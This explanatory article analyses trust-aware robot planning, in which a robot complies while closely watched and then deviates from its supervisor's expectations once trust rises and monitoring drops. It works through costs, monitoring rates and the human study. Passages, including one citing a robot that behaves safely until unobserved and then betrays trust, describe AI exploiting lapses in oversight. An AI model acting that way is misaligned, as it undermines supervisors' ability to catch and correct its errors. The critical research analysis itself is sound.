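# Human trust in robots over repeated tasks, and when a robot may depart from what people expect

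## What a supervisor expects from a robot, and what watching it costs

A person who supervises a robot gives it tasks, watches as much of the work as seems worthwhile, and steps in when something looks wrong. Over many tasks the person forms an opinion of the robot, which affects how closely they watch it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this opinion since the 1980s as trust in automation. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes early findings that users of computer decision aids followed plainly wrong advice, while some operators of control systems ignored information they needed.

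Robotics researchers have since given the robot an estimate of what the supervisor expects and how closely the supervisor is watching, and the robot uses both to plan. Such a robot can build trust by behaving as expected, then later rely on that trust to choose actions that take less effort when nobody is there to question them.

### One errand and two maps

An office robot might fetch coffee for a meeting room every morning. Its supervisor, the person who is responsible for the errand and may watch the robot and stop it, has an outdated floor map that shows a blocked passage. Someone has since cleared the passage, and the robot's map shows it open. Each ordinary action costs one unit. The shortest route on the supervisor's map costs 12 units, while the route through the passage costs 6. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) gave a simulated office robot a coffee errand with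 these costs.

The robot's model is its own description of the task: the actions open to it, what each action requires, changes and costs, the starting state, and the goal. The supervisor's model is what the supervisor believes about the robot's task and abilities. In the office example, the two models differ on one fact about the building, but they can also differ on the robot's body. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a mobile robot called Fetch that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives off, or it may topple. Someone who doesn't know this would think the extra movement was pointless.

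An explicable plan matches what the supervisor expects, given the supervisor's model. Here it is the 12-unit route. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost in the robot's own model, whether or not anyone expects it, and here it is the 6-unit route. But whether a plan is optimal depends on the model. The 12-unit route is optimal in the supervisor's model, which is wrong, and the 6-unit route is only as good as the robot's information. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model is correct, and most of the case for letting a robot surprise people depends on that assumption.

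### Putting a number on surprise

The explicability score measures how well a plan fits the supervisor's expectations. For a plan π and an expected plan π_E it is minus the distance between them:

EX(π) = −δ(π_E, π)

A score of zero means that the robot does exactly what the supervisor expected. Every departure makes the score negative.

The score then depends on the distance δ, which is commonly the difference in cost between the two plans, worked out in the supervisor's model. In another errand from the same experiment, the robot carries coffee from one room to another. On the supervisor's map the expected route costs 13 and the robot's preferred route costs 19, so the preferred route scores 13 − 19 = −6. In the meeting-room errand, the supervisor's map shows the passage as impassable. Planners give an impossible plan an infinite cost, so the score is minus infinity.

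Other distances are less strict. Sreedharan and colleagues list one that equals one minus the fraction of distinct actions, counted across both plans, that the plans share. Suppose the long route has twelve actions, the short one has six, and they share only picking up the cup and putting it down. They then share 2 of 16 distinct actions, which gives a distance of 0.875 and a score of −0.875. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe how to fit the distance to people's ratings of sample plans, because neither distance is measured from the supervisor's own judgments.

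### Comply, explain or deviate

The robot can comply by taking the long route, at a cost of 12 units instead of 6. The supervisor waits longer for the coffee and sees nothing puzzling, but also learns nothing, because a robot that walks around an open passage confirms the old map. Complying can be far worse than taking a detour. In the two-room errand, the expected route has a cost of 500 in the robot's model, compared with 19 for the robot's own choice, because clearing and crossing rubble has a much higher cost than an ordinary step. A supervisor may even expect something the robot cannot do, so Sreedharan and colleagues use the supervisor's model to guide planning and the robot's model to determine what is feasible.

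The robot can instead explain its plan. In this literature, an explanation is information that changes the supervisor's model until the plan makes sense in it. Here, "The passage is clear" would be enough, because the short route has the lowest cost on the corrected map and the supervisor would now expect the robot to take it. Zahedi and Sreedharan add the cost of communicating to the cost of the plan. One simple measure of an explanation's cost is the number of facts it contains, which makes the total cost of the errand 6 + 1 = 7 units.

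A robot may have reasons not to explain its plan, even when explaining lowers the total from twelve to seven. That total counts a message as one unit, which is a modeling choice. A real message takes up the supervisor's attention, which may be worth more than six steps of the robot's time. The robot's model and the supervisor's may also differ in many places, and the shortest sufficient explanation can fail once the supervisor learns more. With Fetch, it is enough to tell the observer that the robot must tuck its arm before moving. But if the observer later finds out that the robot must also crouch before moving, the plan looks wrong again, because the observer doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. An explanation that still works after such discoveries has to contain more facts. Some robots also work with learned internal representations that can't readily be translated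 into words a supervisor would use.

Finally, the robot can deviate by taking the short route without correcting the supervisor's map. This plan has a cost of 6 units and requires no messages, and if the supervisor isn't watching, the coffee arrives sooner. A supervisor who is watching sees the robot head for what the map shows as a dead end, and may well stop it. The robot then incurs the cost of the steps it took without delivering the coffee. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the stranger the plan looks and the less the supervisor trusts the robot, the earlier the supervisor stops it. The robot can also compromise, for example by giving a partial explanation and taking a somewhat less surprising route. Such compromises fall in between on both cost and explicability.

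The best choice can change when a task is repeated. Complying takes the robot six extra units every morning, while a single explanation could be enough for all later mornings if the supervisor remembers it. Zahedi and Sreedharan don't count that saving, because they treat each task as independent of the earlier ones. Sreedharan and colleagues consider a related case in a restaurant, where a robot waiter cannot fit between two tables and takes a roundabout path that puzzles the customers. The owner could put up barriers that make the detour look sensible. In their calculation, the barriers are not worth the money for a single visit but are worth it over ten. They also assume that surprise wears off, with each repetition counting nine tenths as much as the one before, so ten odd detours count about as much as six and a half first ones. This is convenient for the robot, but whether it is good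 for people to get used to odd behavior depends on why the behavior is odd.

### The price of a look

Watching a robot also takes time that a supervisor could spend on other work. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment, watching took about three minutes a round, and participants who watched gave up 100 points that they could have earned by labeling images instead. Those who labeled images kept those points whatever the robot did. A participant gained 100 points if the robot succeeded, lost 200 if it failed, and gained 50 for stopping it.

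These point values imply a threshold for watching the robot. Let p be the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the robot will fail, and suppose that a watching supervisor stops every failure in time and never stops a robot that would have succeeded. Watching is then worth 100 − 50p points on average, and labeling images is worth 200 − 300p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, so a supervisor who cares only about points should label images unless failure is at least 40 percent likely. This high threshold comes from the point values the experimenters chose. If a failure lost 2,000 points, the threshold would be about 5 percent.

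Assuming that the supervisor stops only real failures overstates the value of watching in the coffee case, because a supervisor with an out-of-date map may stop a robot that was about to succeed. Stopping it earns 50 points, but the supervisor would have earned 200 by labeling images instead. The supervisor cannot tell from the map that watching is worth less than it seems.

### Trust as an attitude and as a behavior

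A supervisor who looks away accepts a risk, and the standard definitions of trust centre on accepting such risks. Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) quote two of these definitions in *Normal acts of irrational trust*. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Denise Rousseau and colleagues define it as a psychological state, "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what the other party intends or does. Zahedi and Sreedharan adopt Rousseau's definition and say a supervisor can be vulnerable to a robot in two ways, by not watching it and by watching it do something unexpected without intervening.

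The definition describes a state of mind, but the two examples are behaviors. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, trace this difference to two research traditions. One treats trust as a rational choice, such as a cooperative move in a game, and the other studies the expectations and feelings behind that choice. Research on supervised robots draws on both, so it matters how closely people's attitudes match their behavior.

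People's trust in automation is often only weakly related to how much they depend on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect how much people rely on automation.

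In the office, a supervisor with a deadline may think poorly of the robot and still leave it alone all morning. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note more generally in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Another supervisor may think the robot is excellent but watch every trip because spilled coffee could damage the servers along its route. The second supervisor would rank higher for trust on a questionnaire, but lower if trust were measured by how little each supervisor watches the robot.

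Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for machines, because people rely on a machine as they rely on a stool to hold their weight. If the stool breaks, they may be hurt but are hardly betrayed. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, answer that "trust" is the better word for AI systems because people attribute intentions to them. A robot that chooses its route according to whether its supervisor is looking seems much less like a stool. Whether the trust is warranted is a separate question, which depends on whether the system's actual trustworthiness causes it.

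Most models of supervised robots simplify this. They assign the supervisor one of several trust levels, which represent how willing the supervisor is to rely on the robot without watching it. Each level has a monitoring probability, the chance that the supervisor watches a given task. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's model, the trust level alone determines both watching and intervening, and higher trust means less of each. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out other influences on the supervisor, such as a deadline.

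### Planning over many mornings

On a single morning the robot only has to compare the costs of its plans, but over a year it also has to consider how each day's choice affects the supervisor's trust the next day. The usual tool for this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state and the robot picks an action, which has a cost. The world then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In the office, the state can be the supervisor's trust level and the action can be the choice between the long route and the short one. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, chosen to minimize the total expected cost.

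Later costs usually count for less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, tomorrow's 12 units count as 10.8 today, and the next day's 12 count as 9.72. The total is then 120 units if the robot takes the long route forever, and 60 if it takes the short route forever and nobody ever stops it. The robot could therefore gain at most 60 units from never having to comply.

Because the model considers only the present state, it treats two supervisors with the same trust level today as identical, even if the robot let one of them down last month and has since regained their trust, while the other has never had a complaint. A modeler can add history to the state, but this makes the problem larger.

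In an ordinary MDP, the robot can also see which state it is in. Zahedi and Sreedharan let the robot learn the trust level directly, for example by asking the supervisor some questions. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, so the robot assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose the robot thinks the supervisor's trust is equally likely to be high or low, and that a trusting supervisor watches one morning in five and a distrustful one four mornings in five. After one unwatched morning, the probability of high trust rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the supervisor was just busy, the robot has drawn the wrong conclusion, because its model doesn't include that possibility.

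In both kinds of model, the robot's behavior affects how likely the supervisor is to watch it later, and the chance of being watched affects which route is best for the robot. As the coffee robot takes the long way round for some weeks, the supervisor, who has other work, watches it less and less. The question is how the robot's behavior changes when it is watched less.

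## A planner that first earns trust and then follows its own cheaper plans

As trust grows, the supervisor checks less often and is less likely to stop a plan that looks wrong, so the coffee robot risks less by taking its short route. Zahedi and Sreedharan built a planner that takes this into account. Before each errand, the robot decides whether to do what the supervisor expects or to follow its own more efficient plan. In most of the settings they tried, the robot complies while trust is low and deviates once trust is high.

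### Trust levels as states

The planner works in two layers. For each errand, an ordinary planning program finds the possible plans, action by action, and a Markov decision process over the supervisor's trust levels then picks one.

Zahedi and Sreedharan divide a trust score between 0 and 1 into four equal levels. Each level has a fixed errand, and the robot knows all four errands in advance. A supervisor might do something similar by giving the robot different jobs as it earns trust. This setup also keeps the problem small, because the robot can prepare its plans for every errand beforehand, and if it chooses between two plans at each level, there are only sixteen possible policies.

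For each errand, the robot can choose its explicable plan, its optimal plan or a balanced plan that compromises between the two. If several plans have an explicability score of zero, the robot uses the most efficient one. A plan also counts as explicable if the robot fully explains it first.

Another input to the model is ω(i), the probability that a supervisor at trust level i monitors an errand. Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated it from their experiment with human supervisors, leaving out participants who worked with the trust-aware robot to avoid biasing the estimates toward their own model. From the lowest trust level to the highest, the estimates were 0.721, 0.638, 0.523 and 0.233. Most of the drop occurs between the two highest levels.

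### How trust rises and falls

Trust rises by one level after an explicable plan, whether or not the supervisor watched, unless it is already at the highest level.

After any other plan, the outcome depends on whether the supervisor watched and on how strange the plan looked. Let q be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for plans with a better explicability score. At trust level i the probabilities are:

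- Trust rises one level: 1 − ω(i)
- Trust stays the same: ω(i) × q
- Trust falls one level: ω(i) × (1 − q)

The first line covers the case in which the robot deviates and nobody is watching. The supervisor later finds the coffee on the table and has no reason to think that anything unusual happened, so in this model trust rises just as it would have if the robot had complied.

If the robot follows a balanced plan with q = 0.5 at the second trust level, trust has a 36.2 percent chance of rising, a 31.9 percent chance of staying the same and a 31.9 percent chance of falling. In their tests, Zahedi and Sreedharan set q to zero for the optimal plan, so trust always drops a level when the supervisor sees the robot take it. At the highest level, trust cannot rise further, and it stays there if the robot deviates unseen.

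These rules let a robot regain trust quickly. One observed deviation lowers trust by one level, and one compliant errand restores it. Real supervisors may be less forgiving. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, point out that a model with the same parameters for good and bad performance may fail to describe people whose trust is "quick to lose, slow to gain". They used separate parameters for each and fitted them to data from 51 people, who each supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for survivors.

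### The price of being caught on one errand

The expected cost of a plan π at trust level i is an average over the watched and unwatched cases:

C(i, π) = (1 − ω(i)) × C_e(π) + ω(i) × C_w(π)

C_e is the full cost of carrying out the plan, including any explanation. C_w is the cost when the supervisor is watching. For an explicable plan the two are equal, because the supervisor has no reason to interfere. For an unexpected plan, C_w is the cost of the steps the robot takes before the supervisor stops it, plus a penalty for not reaching the goal.

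The formula has no separate term for the supervisor's time. If watching an errand cost the team m units, the expected cost would rise by ω(i) × m whichever plan the robot chose. High trust would then be worth more, because it reduces the time the supervisor spends watching.

For a robot that considers only the current errand, it is easy to work out when deviating pays. Let X be the cost of being caught, which is C_w for the optimal plan. Deviating is cheaper if (1 − ω) × C_opt + ω × X is less than C_exp, the cost of the explicable plan. Rearranged, this becomes:

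X < C_opt + (C_exp − C_opt) / ω

At the second level, the robot saves 12 − 6 = 6 units by deviating. Dividing by 0.638 gives 9.4, and adding the short route's cost of 6 gives a limit of 15.4. The table repeats this calculation for all four levels. The costs and monitoring probabilities come from Zahedi and Sreedharan, and the last column is calculated from those values.

| Trust level | Monitoring probability | Cost of explicable plan | Cost of optimal plan | Deviating is cheaper if being caught costs less than |
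|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 8 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 12 | 6 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 17 | 8 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 500 | 19 | 2,083 |

The limit in the table rises both because the supervisor watches less at higher levels and because the errands change, which increases the saving from deviating from 2 units to 481. If the robot had the 12-or-6 coffee errand at every level, the limits would be 14.3, 15.4, 17.5 and 31.8, so less monitoring alone slightly more than doubles the limit. The jump to 2,083 comes from the fourth errand, where the supervisor expects the robot to go through rubble.

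Suppose the penalty for being caught is 20 units at every level. According to the table, the robot should comply at the first two levels and deviate at the last two. But the table doesn't account for the future. A robot that wasn't trying to build trust would behave the same way, because the later errands offer more to gain and less risk of being caught. So this pattern alone doesn't show that the robot complied early in order to deviate later.

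The limits would also be tighter if the robot could explain itself with a short message. The short route plus a one-unit message totals 7 units. Since the model uses the plan with the lowest total that fully meets the supervisor's expectations, this would replace the 12-unit detour as the explicable plan. Staying silent would then save one unit instead of six, and at the second level it would be worthwhile only if the penalty for being caught were below about 7.6. In the errands that Zahedi and Sreedharan tested, the explicable plan was always the best route on the supervisor's map. Their robot could take a silent shortcut or a detour, but could not send a short message.

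### Giving up a saving today for trust tomorrow

A robot that looks ahead also considers how each choice affects later errands, and the discount factor sets how much those errands count. Zahedi and Sreedharan describe discounting as a way to control how aggressively the robot pursues higher trust. Weaker discounting favors faster gains in trust because later benefits then weigh more against the extra cost of the current plan.

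The coffee errand shows how this can change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot runs the same errand every morning at every trust level, with plan costs of 12 and 6 and a discount factor of 0.9. The supervisor stops a suspicious trip after four steps, and the missing coffee adds a penalty of 12, so being caught costs 16. The figures below are calculated from the published monitoring estimates.

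At the third level, deviating costs 0.477 × 6 + 0.523 × 16 = 11.2 units on average and complying costs 12, so a robot that considered only this morning would deviate. But complying is certain to bring it to the highest level tomorrow, where deviating costs only 8.3 units on average. Deviating today would drop it to the second level more than half of the time. If the robot makes the best choices from then on, the discounted total cost is 92.7 units when it complies today and 94.6 when it deviates. It therefore complies, giving up an average saving of about 0.8 units this morning for the sake of trust. Overall, the robot complies at the first three levels and deviates only at the highest.

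Starting from the lowest trust level, this policy has an expected total cost of about 98 units, compared with 120 for always complying. The robot therefore saves about 22 units, a little over a third of the maximum possible saving of 60. It loses the rest on the mornings it spends earning trust and the trips on which the supervisor stops it.

Looking ahead has a different effect with the four errands from the table. If being caught costs 20 and the discount factor is 0.5, the best policy is to comply at the first two trust levels and deviate at the last two. The expected total cost rises with the starting level, at about 22, 27, 30 and 37 units, because higher trust brings a more costly errand. Zahedi and Sreedharan write that higher trust levels generally go with higher expected value. That holds when the errand stays the same, as in the coffee example, but not for these four errands with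 these numbers. Looking ahead even makes the robot somewhat more willing to deviate at the second level. It would do so if being caught cost less than about 20, compared with 15.4 in the table.

### How often the robot deviates in the long run

The most common policy in Zahedi and Sreedharan's tests was to comply at trust levels 1 and 2 and deviate at levels 3 and 4. We can again use their estimates to calculate how often such a robot deviates after many errands, assuming each deviation the person sees lowers trust by one level.

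A robot that starts at the lowest level reaches the third after two errands and never falls back to the lowest. Now consider 100 errands at the third level:

- The supervisor sees 52.3 of these deviations. Each one sends the robot to the second level, where it complies once and returns. That adds 52.3 errands at the second level.
- The other 47.7 go unseen and take the robot to the highest level. It stays there until the supervisor sees a deviation, which takes 1/0.233 = 4.3 errands on average. That adds about 204.7 errands at the highest level.

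The robot deviates in every errand at the two upper levels, which is 304.7 of the 357 errands, or about 85 percent. The supervisor sees 100 of these deviations, about a third, with 52.3 at the third level and 47.7 at the highest.

The robot therefore complies for only two errands before it starts to deviate. After that, it complies only when the supervisor has caught it often enough to push trust down to the second level. It can do this because trust recovers easily in the model. If each deviation the supervisor saw lowered trust by two levels instead of one, the same policy would lead to deviations in about 67 percent of errands. A different estimate of monitoring changes the result less. *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, Zahedi's (2023) doctoral dissertation, gives a second set of monitoring probabilities: 0.673, 0.628, 0.565 and 0.282. With these, the robot deviates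 in about 82 percent of errands, and the supervisor sees 39 percent of the deviations.

In this calculation, the supervisor also spends less time watching a robot that always complies. That robot reaches the highest trust level and stays there, so the supervisor watches 23 percent of its errands. The deviating robot repeatedly loses and regains trust, so the supervisor watches 37 percent. Any gain to the team from deviating therefore has to come from more efficient plans.

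With the errands in the table, that gain is very large, almost entirely because of the rubble. The compliant robot ends up with a cost of 500 units per errand. The deviating robot's average cost is 11.2 units plus 0.28 times the cost of being caught, so it does better unless being caught costs more than about 1,745 units. If the fourth errand had the same costs as the third, the compliant robot's cost would be 17 units per errand, and the deviating robot would do better only if being caught cost less than about 38 units.

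### The rover on Mars

Zahedi and Sreedharan also tried the planner on a simulated Mars rover that collects soil, rock and metal samples, takes images and sends the data. An astronaut supervises the rover but has an outdated idea of what it can do. The rover can carry several samples at once, but the astronaut believes it has to empty its store before each new one. The astronaut also believes the rover must send its soil and metal data from a place before taking a picture there.

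In one task, the rover has to collect metal at two places and report on both. The astronaut expects a plan with seven actions. The rover's own plan has six because it doesn't empty the store between the two samples. The shorter plan looks impossible to the astronaut, so seeing it always lowers trust.

The four monitoring probabilities here were assumed, not measured, and fell from 1 at the lowest level to 0.74, 0.49 and finally 0.24 at the highest. The resulting policy was more cautious than the usual one in the office, since the rover complied at the first three levels and deviated only at the fourth. Starting from the lowest level, its expected value was −179.34, compared with −415.89 for a rover that always complied. These values are negative discounted costs, so the trust-aware rover's expected cost was about 57 percent lower. The two rovers act identically until they reach the highest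 level, so the whole difference comes from what they do there.

At the highest trust level, the astronaut monitors the rover with probability 0.24, so the chance of seeing it at least once in four tasks is about two in three. Zahedi and Sreedharan therefore overstate their explanation for the rover's deviation at that level, which is that the astronaut is likely never to observe it. The policy still works well in the model, because a rover that has dropped to the third level needs only one compliant task to return. In the long run, the rover would deviate in about 81 percent of its tasks, and the astronaut would see about a quarter of those deviations.

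### How robust the policy is

To find out how far the policy depended on particular numbers, Zahedi and Sreedharan varied them one at a time in the office errands. They tried:

- the same monitoring probability at every level, from 0 to 1
- monitoring that starts at certainty and falls by a fixed amount per level, with different amounts
- discount factors from 0.001 to 1, for a supervisor who always watches, one who watches a fifth of the time, and one who watches less as trust grows
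- three different sets of trust scores for the four levels
- ten random assignments of the errands to the levels

Most settings produced the policy of complying at the first two levels and deviating at the last two, which the paper calls "very robust". The tests cover a wide range of supervisors. Randomly assigning errands to levels is also a useful check, because in the standard order the errand with by far the largest saving is at the level with the least monitoring.

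However, they did not vary the penalty for failing an errand, and the policy is sensitive to it. The usual policy has the lowest cost only if the cost of being caught is between about 20 and 31 units, assuming their estimated monitoring probabilities, the standard order of errands, a discount factor of 0.5 and the same cost of being caught at every level. If that cost is lower, the robot also deviates at the second level, and if it is higher, the robot complies at the third. The designer's choice of penalty therefore determines how much trust the robot needs before it starts to deviate. Where failures are penalized more heavily, a supervisor should expect the same planner to behave well for longer, even if the robot is no more reliable.

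### Why the team gains, and what that takes for granted

Zahedi and Sreedharan argue that deviation helps both the robot and its supervisor. The robot's costs in their model are meant to represent the team's costs, including the penalty for a failed errand. If the robot's model is correct, its unexpected plan reaches the goal at lower cost. In that case, a supervisor who objected would be mistaken, and stopping the robot would waste the steps it had already taken. A supervisor who trusts the robot enough to look away lets the better plan go ahead and can do other work in the meantime. In their experiment with human supervisors, the combined cost of the robot's plans and the monitoring was lower with this planner than with a robot that always complied with expectations.

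The argument assumes that the robot's model is correct, which rules out any benefit from oversight. Under this assumption, an unwatched robot never fails, so the supervisor is wrong every time they stop a deviation, and watching can only make the team's result worse. Zahedi and Sreedharan accept that real robots can be wrong about their task, and suggest that a robot unsure of its model should account for the chance of an unwatched failure and not seek complete trust.

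The same calculation could serve a robot whose goals differ from the supervisor's. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a robot that chooses safe and costly plans until the human stops observing it, and then breaks that trust when the stakes are high. The equations, which contain costs, monitoring probabilities and changes in trust, don't rule this out. The result is good for the team only because the designer used the team's costs.

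The robot also needs to know how much the supervisor trusts it. In the experiment, participants filled in a short trust questionnaire after every round, but few supervisors would do that every day at work. Zahedi and Sreedharan name as the natural next step a version based on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot would estimate trust from what it can observe.

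Planners for other kinds of repeated encounter already infer what a person believes about the robot. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving vehicle that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. The vehicle estimates how assertive or defensive the driver thinks it is from the driver's actions, the gap between the vehicles and how fast that gap is closing. This belief is hard to infer because it affects the driver's actions only through the driver's strategy at that moment. A driver who gives way may think the vehicle is pushy, or may just be in no hurry. A robot that infers trust from monitoring has the same problem, since a supervisor may check on it less often because they are busy.

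Because errands in the model are independent, a supervisor whose map shows a passage as blocked does not correct it even after watching the robot cross that passage ten times.

Finally, the model depends on trust being a good predictor of monitoring. Zahedi found a correlation of about −0.2 between people's trust scores and their decisions to monitor, over some 1,100 decisions. People monitored less when they trusted the robot more, and with so many decisions the relationship is very unlikely to be chance, but it is weak. The four monitoring probabilities are averages over people and rounds, so a robot that relies on them can be badly wrong about the particular supervisor it works for.

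## The 2023 experiment with human supervisors

The planner assumes that a robot that complies while its supervisor is watching closely can deviate later without losing much trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan tested this with 79 participants, nearly all of them computer science or engineering students at their university, who each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. The team's cost was far lower with the trust-aware robot than with one that always complied, and participants ended up trusting it more than robots that always deviated or deviated at random. But almost all of the cost saving came from a single errand. The robot's plans also never failed, so participants had nothing to lose by trusting it.

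### Ten rounds of watching or labeling

At the start of each round, participants chose between watching the robot and labeling pictures of animals and objects for extra points. Those who watched saw the robot move step by step across a grid map and could stop it at any time. At the end of the round, everyone learned whether the robot had reached its goal.

Participants saw only the supervisor's map. The instructions told them to expect the shortest route, but also that the robot might sense or believe something about the map that they did not, and that it might be wrong. A participant who saw the robot head for a blocked passage therefore had reasons both to stop it and to wait.

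Participants had little money at stake. According to the paper, they earned a bonus of one cent per point, but their instructions gave the rate as one cent per ten points, up to $2. The lower rate seems more likely, because the highest possible score, for labeling images in all ten rounds while the robot succeeded every time, was 2,000 points, which would earn exactly $2. At this rate, watching a round cost a participant ten cents. Everyone also received a base payment of $10 whatever they did.

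After every round, participants answered four questions from Bonnie Muir's questionnaire on trust in automation. They rated how predictable the robot was from moment to moment, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The average of these ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, was the trust score that determined the next errand.

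Each participant supervised one of four robots. The trust-aware robot complied at the two lower trust levels and deviated at the two higher ones. Another robot always complied, a third always deviated, and a fourth chose at random each round whether to comply or deviate.

### Who trusted which robot

Before analyzing the results, Zahedi and Sreedharan removed everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. They don't state how many people were left, but their statistics imply it. For a before-and-after comparison, the test statistic t equals the effect size d times the square root of the number of people. For the trust-aware robot, t was 3.55 and d was 0.84, which gives 18 people. The same calculation gives 10, 11 and 13 for the other groups. These numbers match the degrees of freedom in the paper's other tests.

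In the table, d is the average change in trust from the first round to the last, divided by how much that change varied between people.

| Robot | Recruited | Analyzed (calculated) | Average trust in round 10 | Change in trust, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Always complies | 18 | 10 | shown only in a graph | 1.59 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 | −0.05 |
| Always deviates | 17 | 13 | 0.385 | −0.05 |

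The clearest result is the gap in trust between the trust-aware robot and the one that always deviated. The gap was 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small. Trust in the robot that always deviated hardly changed over the ten rounds, so it must already have been low after the first.

The evidence against the random robot is weaker. Zahedi and Sreedharan used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and got p = 0.032 for the last round. A two-tailed test would give about 0.064, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. However, trust grew significantly more with the trust-aware robot than with the random one.

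The paper doesn't report how often the trust-aware robot deviated or how many of those deviations people saw. If it deviated as often as the random robot and still earned more trust, then the timing of its deviations matters. If it deviated less often, people may have trusted it more simply because it complied more.

Trust also grew when the robot always complied. Zahedi and Sreedharan found no significant difference in growth between that robot and the trust-aware one (p = 0.149), and took this as a sign that a robot loses little trust by deviating. But with 18 people in one group and 10 in the other, the test could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation. The published statistics imply that trust grew faster with the compliant robot by about 0.6 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4, so the two robots may have built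 trust about equally well, or the compliant one may have been much better at it.

An equivalence test could have shown that the two were similar. In this kind of test, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, then tests whether the true difference is smaller. Zahedi used one for a different experiment in the dissertation, but not for this comparison.

In Zahedi and Sreedharan's model, the trust-aware robot performs only about 57 percent of its errands at the highest trust level in the long run, while the compliant robot stays at that level. This suggests that trust in the trust-aware robot would not catch up over a longer period, although they expect it to.

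### One errand accounts for the saving

Over ten rounds, the trust-aware robot's team had an average cost of 155.97 units, compared with 3,170.20 for the team whose robot always complied. These totals add the cost of the robot's plans to the number of minutes the participant spent watching, so one minute of a person's time counts as much as one step by the robot.

Almost all of the difference comes from the 500-unit trip through rubble at the highest trust level. Complying on the other three errands costs at most 17 units each, so without the rubble, a robot that always complied would have cost at most 200 units over ten rounds, including 30 for a participant who watched every time. To average 3,170, it must have gone through the rubble about six times per participant, which accounts for about 98 percent of the total.

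The order of the errands made this worse for the compliant robot. Higher trust led to higher-cost errands, so the robot that earned the most trust also faced the most rubble, while a robot that people distrusted stayed on low-cost errands. The robot that always deviated had an average final trust score in the second level, where its plan had a cost of only 6 units, so its total cost was probably lower than the trust-aware robot's. Zahedi and Sreedharan report that the trust-aware robot had lower costs than the compliant and random robots, but they don't claim that it had lower costs than the one that always deviated.

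Participants earned 100 points for a successful errand whether the robot's plan cost 19 units or 500, so the cost of the rubble did not affect their reward. A real team might care a great deal about the time a robot spends clearing rubble, and then the saving would be real. But the experiment doesn't show that trust-aware planning usually saves this much, because the size of the saving depends on a cost the experimenters chose.

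The totals may also leave out the planner's penalty for a failed errand, because Zahedi and Sreedharan mention only plan costs and watching time when describing the totals. Without that penalty, a robot that someone stops after four steps would have a lower total than one that delivers the coffee. The paper doesn't report how often participants stopped the robot.

The statistics for the cost comparison also contain an error, though it probably doesn't affect the conclusion. The paper gives a standard deviation of 4,044.63 for the compliant robot's total cost. That is impossible if each errand cost at most 500 units, because the total for ten errands could then have a standard deviation of no more than about 2,600. A standard t-test using the printed figures gives t = 3.2, but the paper reports 9.63. The published conference version has the same numbers.

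Dividing the printed standard deviation by three gives 1,348, which is possible, and the test then gives exactly 9.63. The group had ten people, so calculating the standard deviation should have included dividing by nine before taking the square root. Someone most likely left out that division when calculating the figure for the text, which would make the printed figure three times too large and the t value correct. The difference is statistically significant with either figure, but the result still depends just as much on the rubble.

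### The people who looked away

Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded 27 of the 79 participants for watching three rounds or fewer, reasoning that they hadn't seen enough of the robot to notice how it behaved. This makes sense for a study of how people react to deviations they see. But the planner saves effort by deviating when nobody is watching, so it should work best with the excluded supervisors, who watched least.

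Leaving them out probably made the differences in trust look larger. A participant who labeled images in every round would have learned each time that the robot had succeeded but would never have seen it deviate, and so had little reason to rate one robot below another. Because some ordinary supervisors hardly ever look, the robot's choice of plan may matter less for trust among supervisors in general than it did among the participants who remained.

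The exclusions were also uneven across the groups, removing 8 of the 18 people with the compliant robot and 9 of the 20 with the random one, but only 6 of the 24 with the trust-aware robot and 4 of the 17 with the robot that always deviated. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. But how often people watch depends partly on what the robot does, so excluding people for watching too little can leave groups that differ in other ways, such as how cautious their members are.

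The weak correlation that Zahedi found between trust and monitoring probably reflects a real link, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported test suggests. The dissertation reports 558 pairs of trust scores and decisions, nine from each of 62 participants in the same experiment. But the degrees of freedom in the correlation test correspond to 1,116 pairs, twice as many, and removing five outliers lowers the count by ten, so the analysis probably included every pair twice. A correlation of −0.2 would still be unlikely to arise by chance among 558 independent decisions, but these are not independent, since each person made nine of them.

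### A robot whose plans always worked

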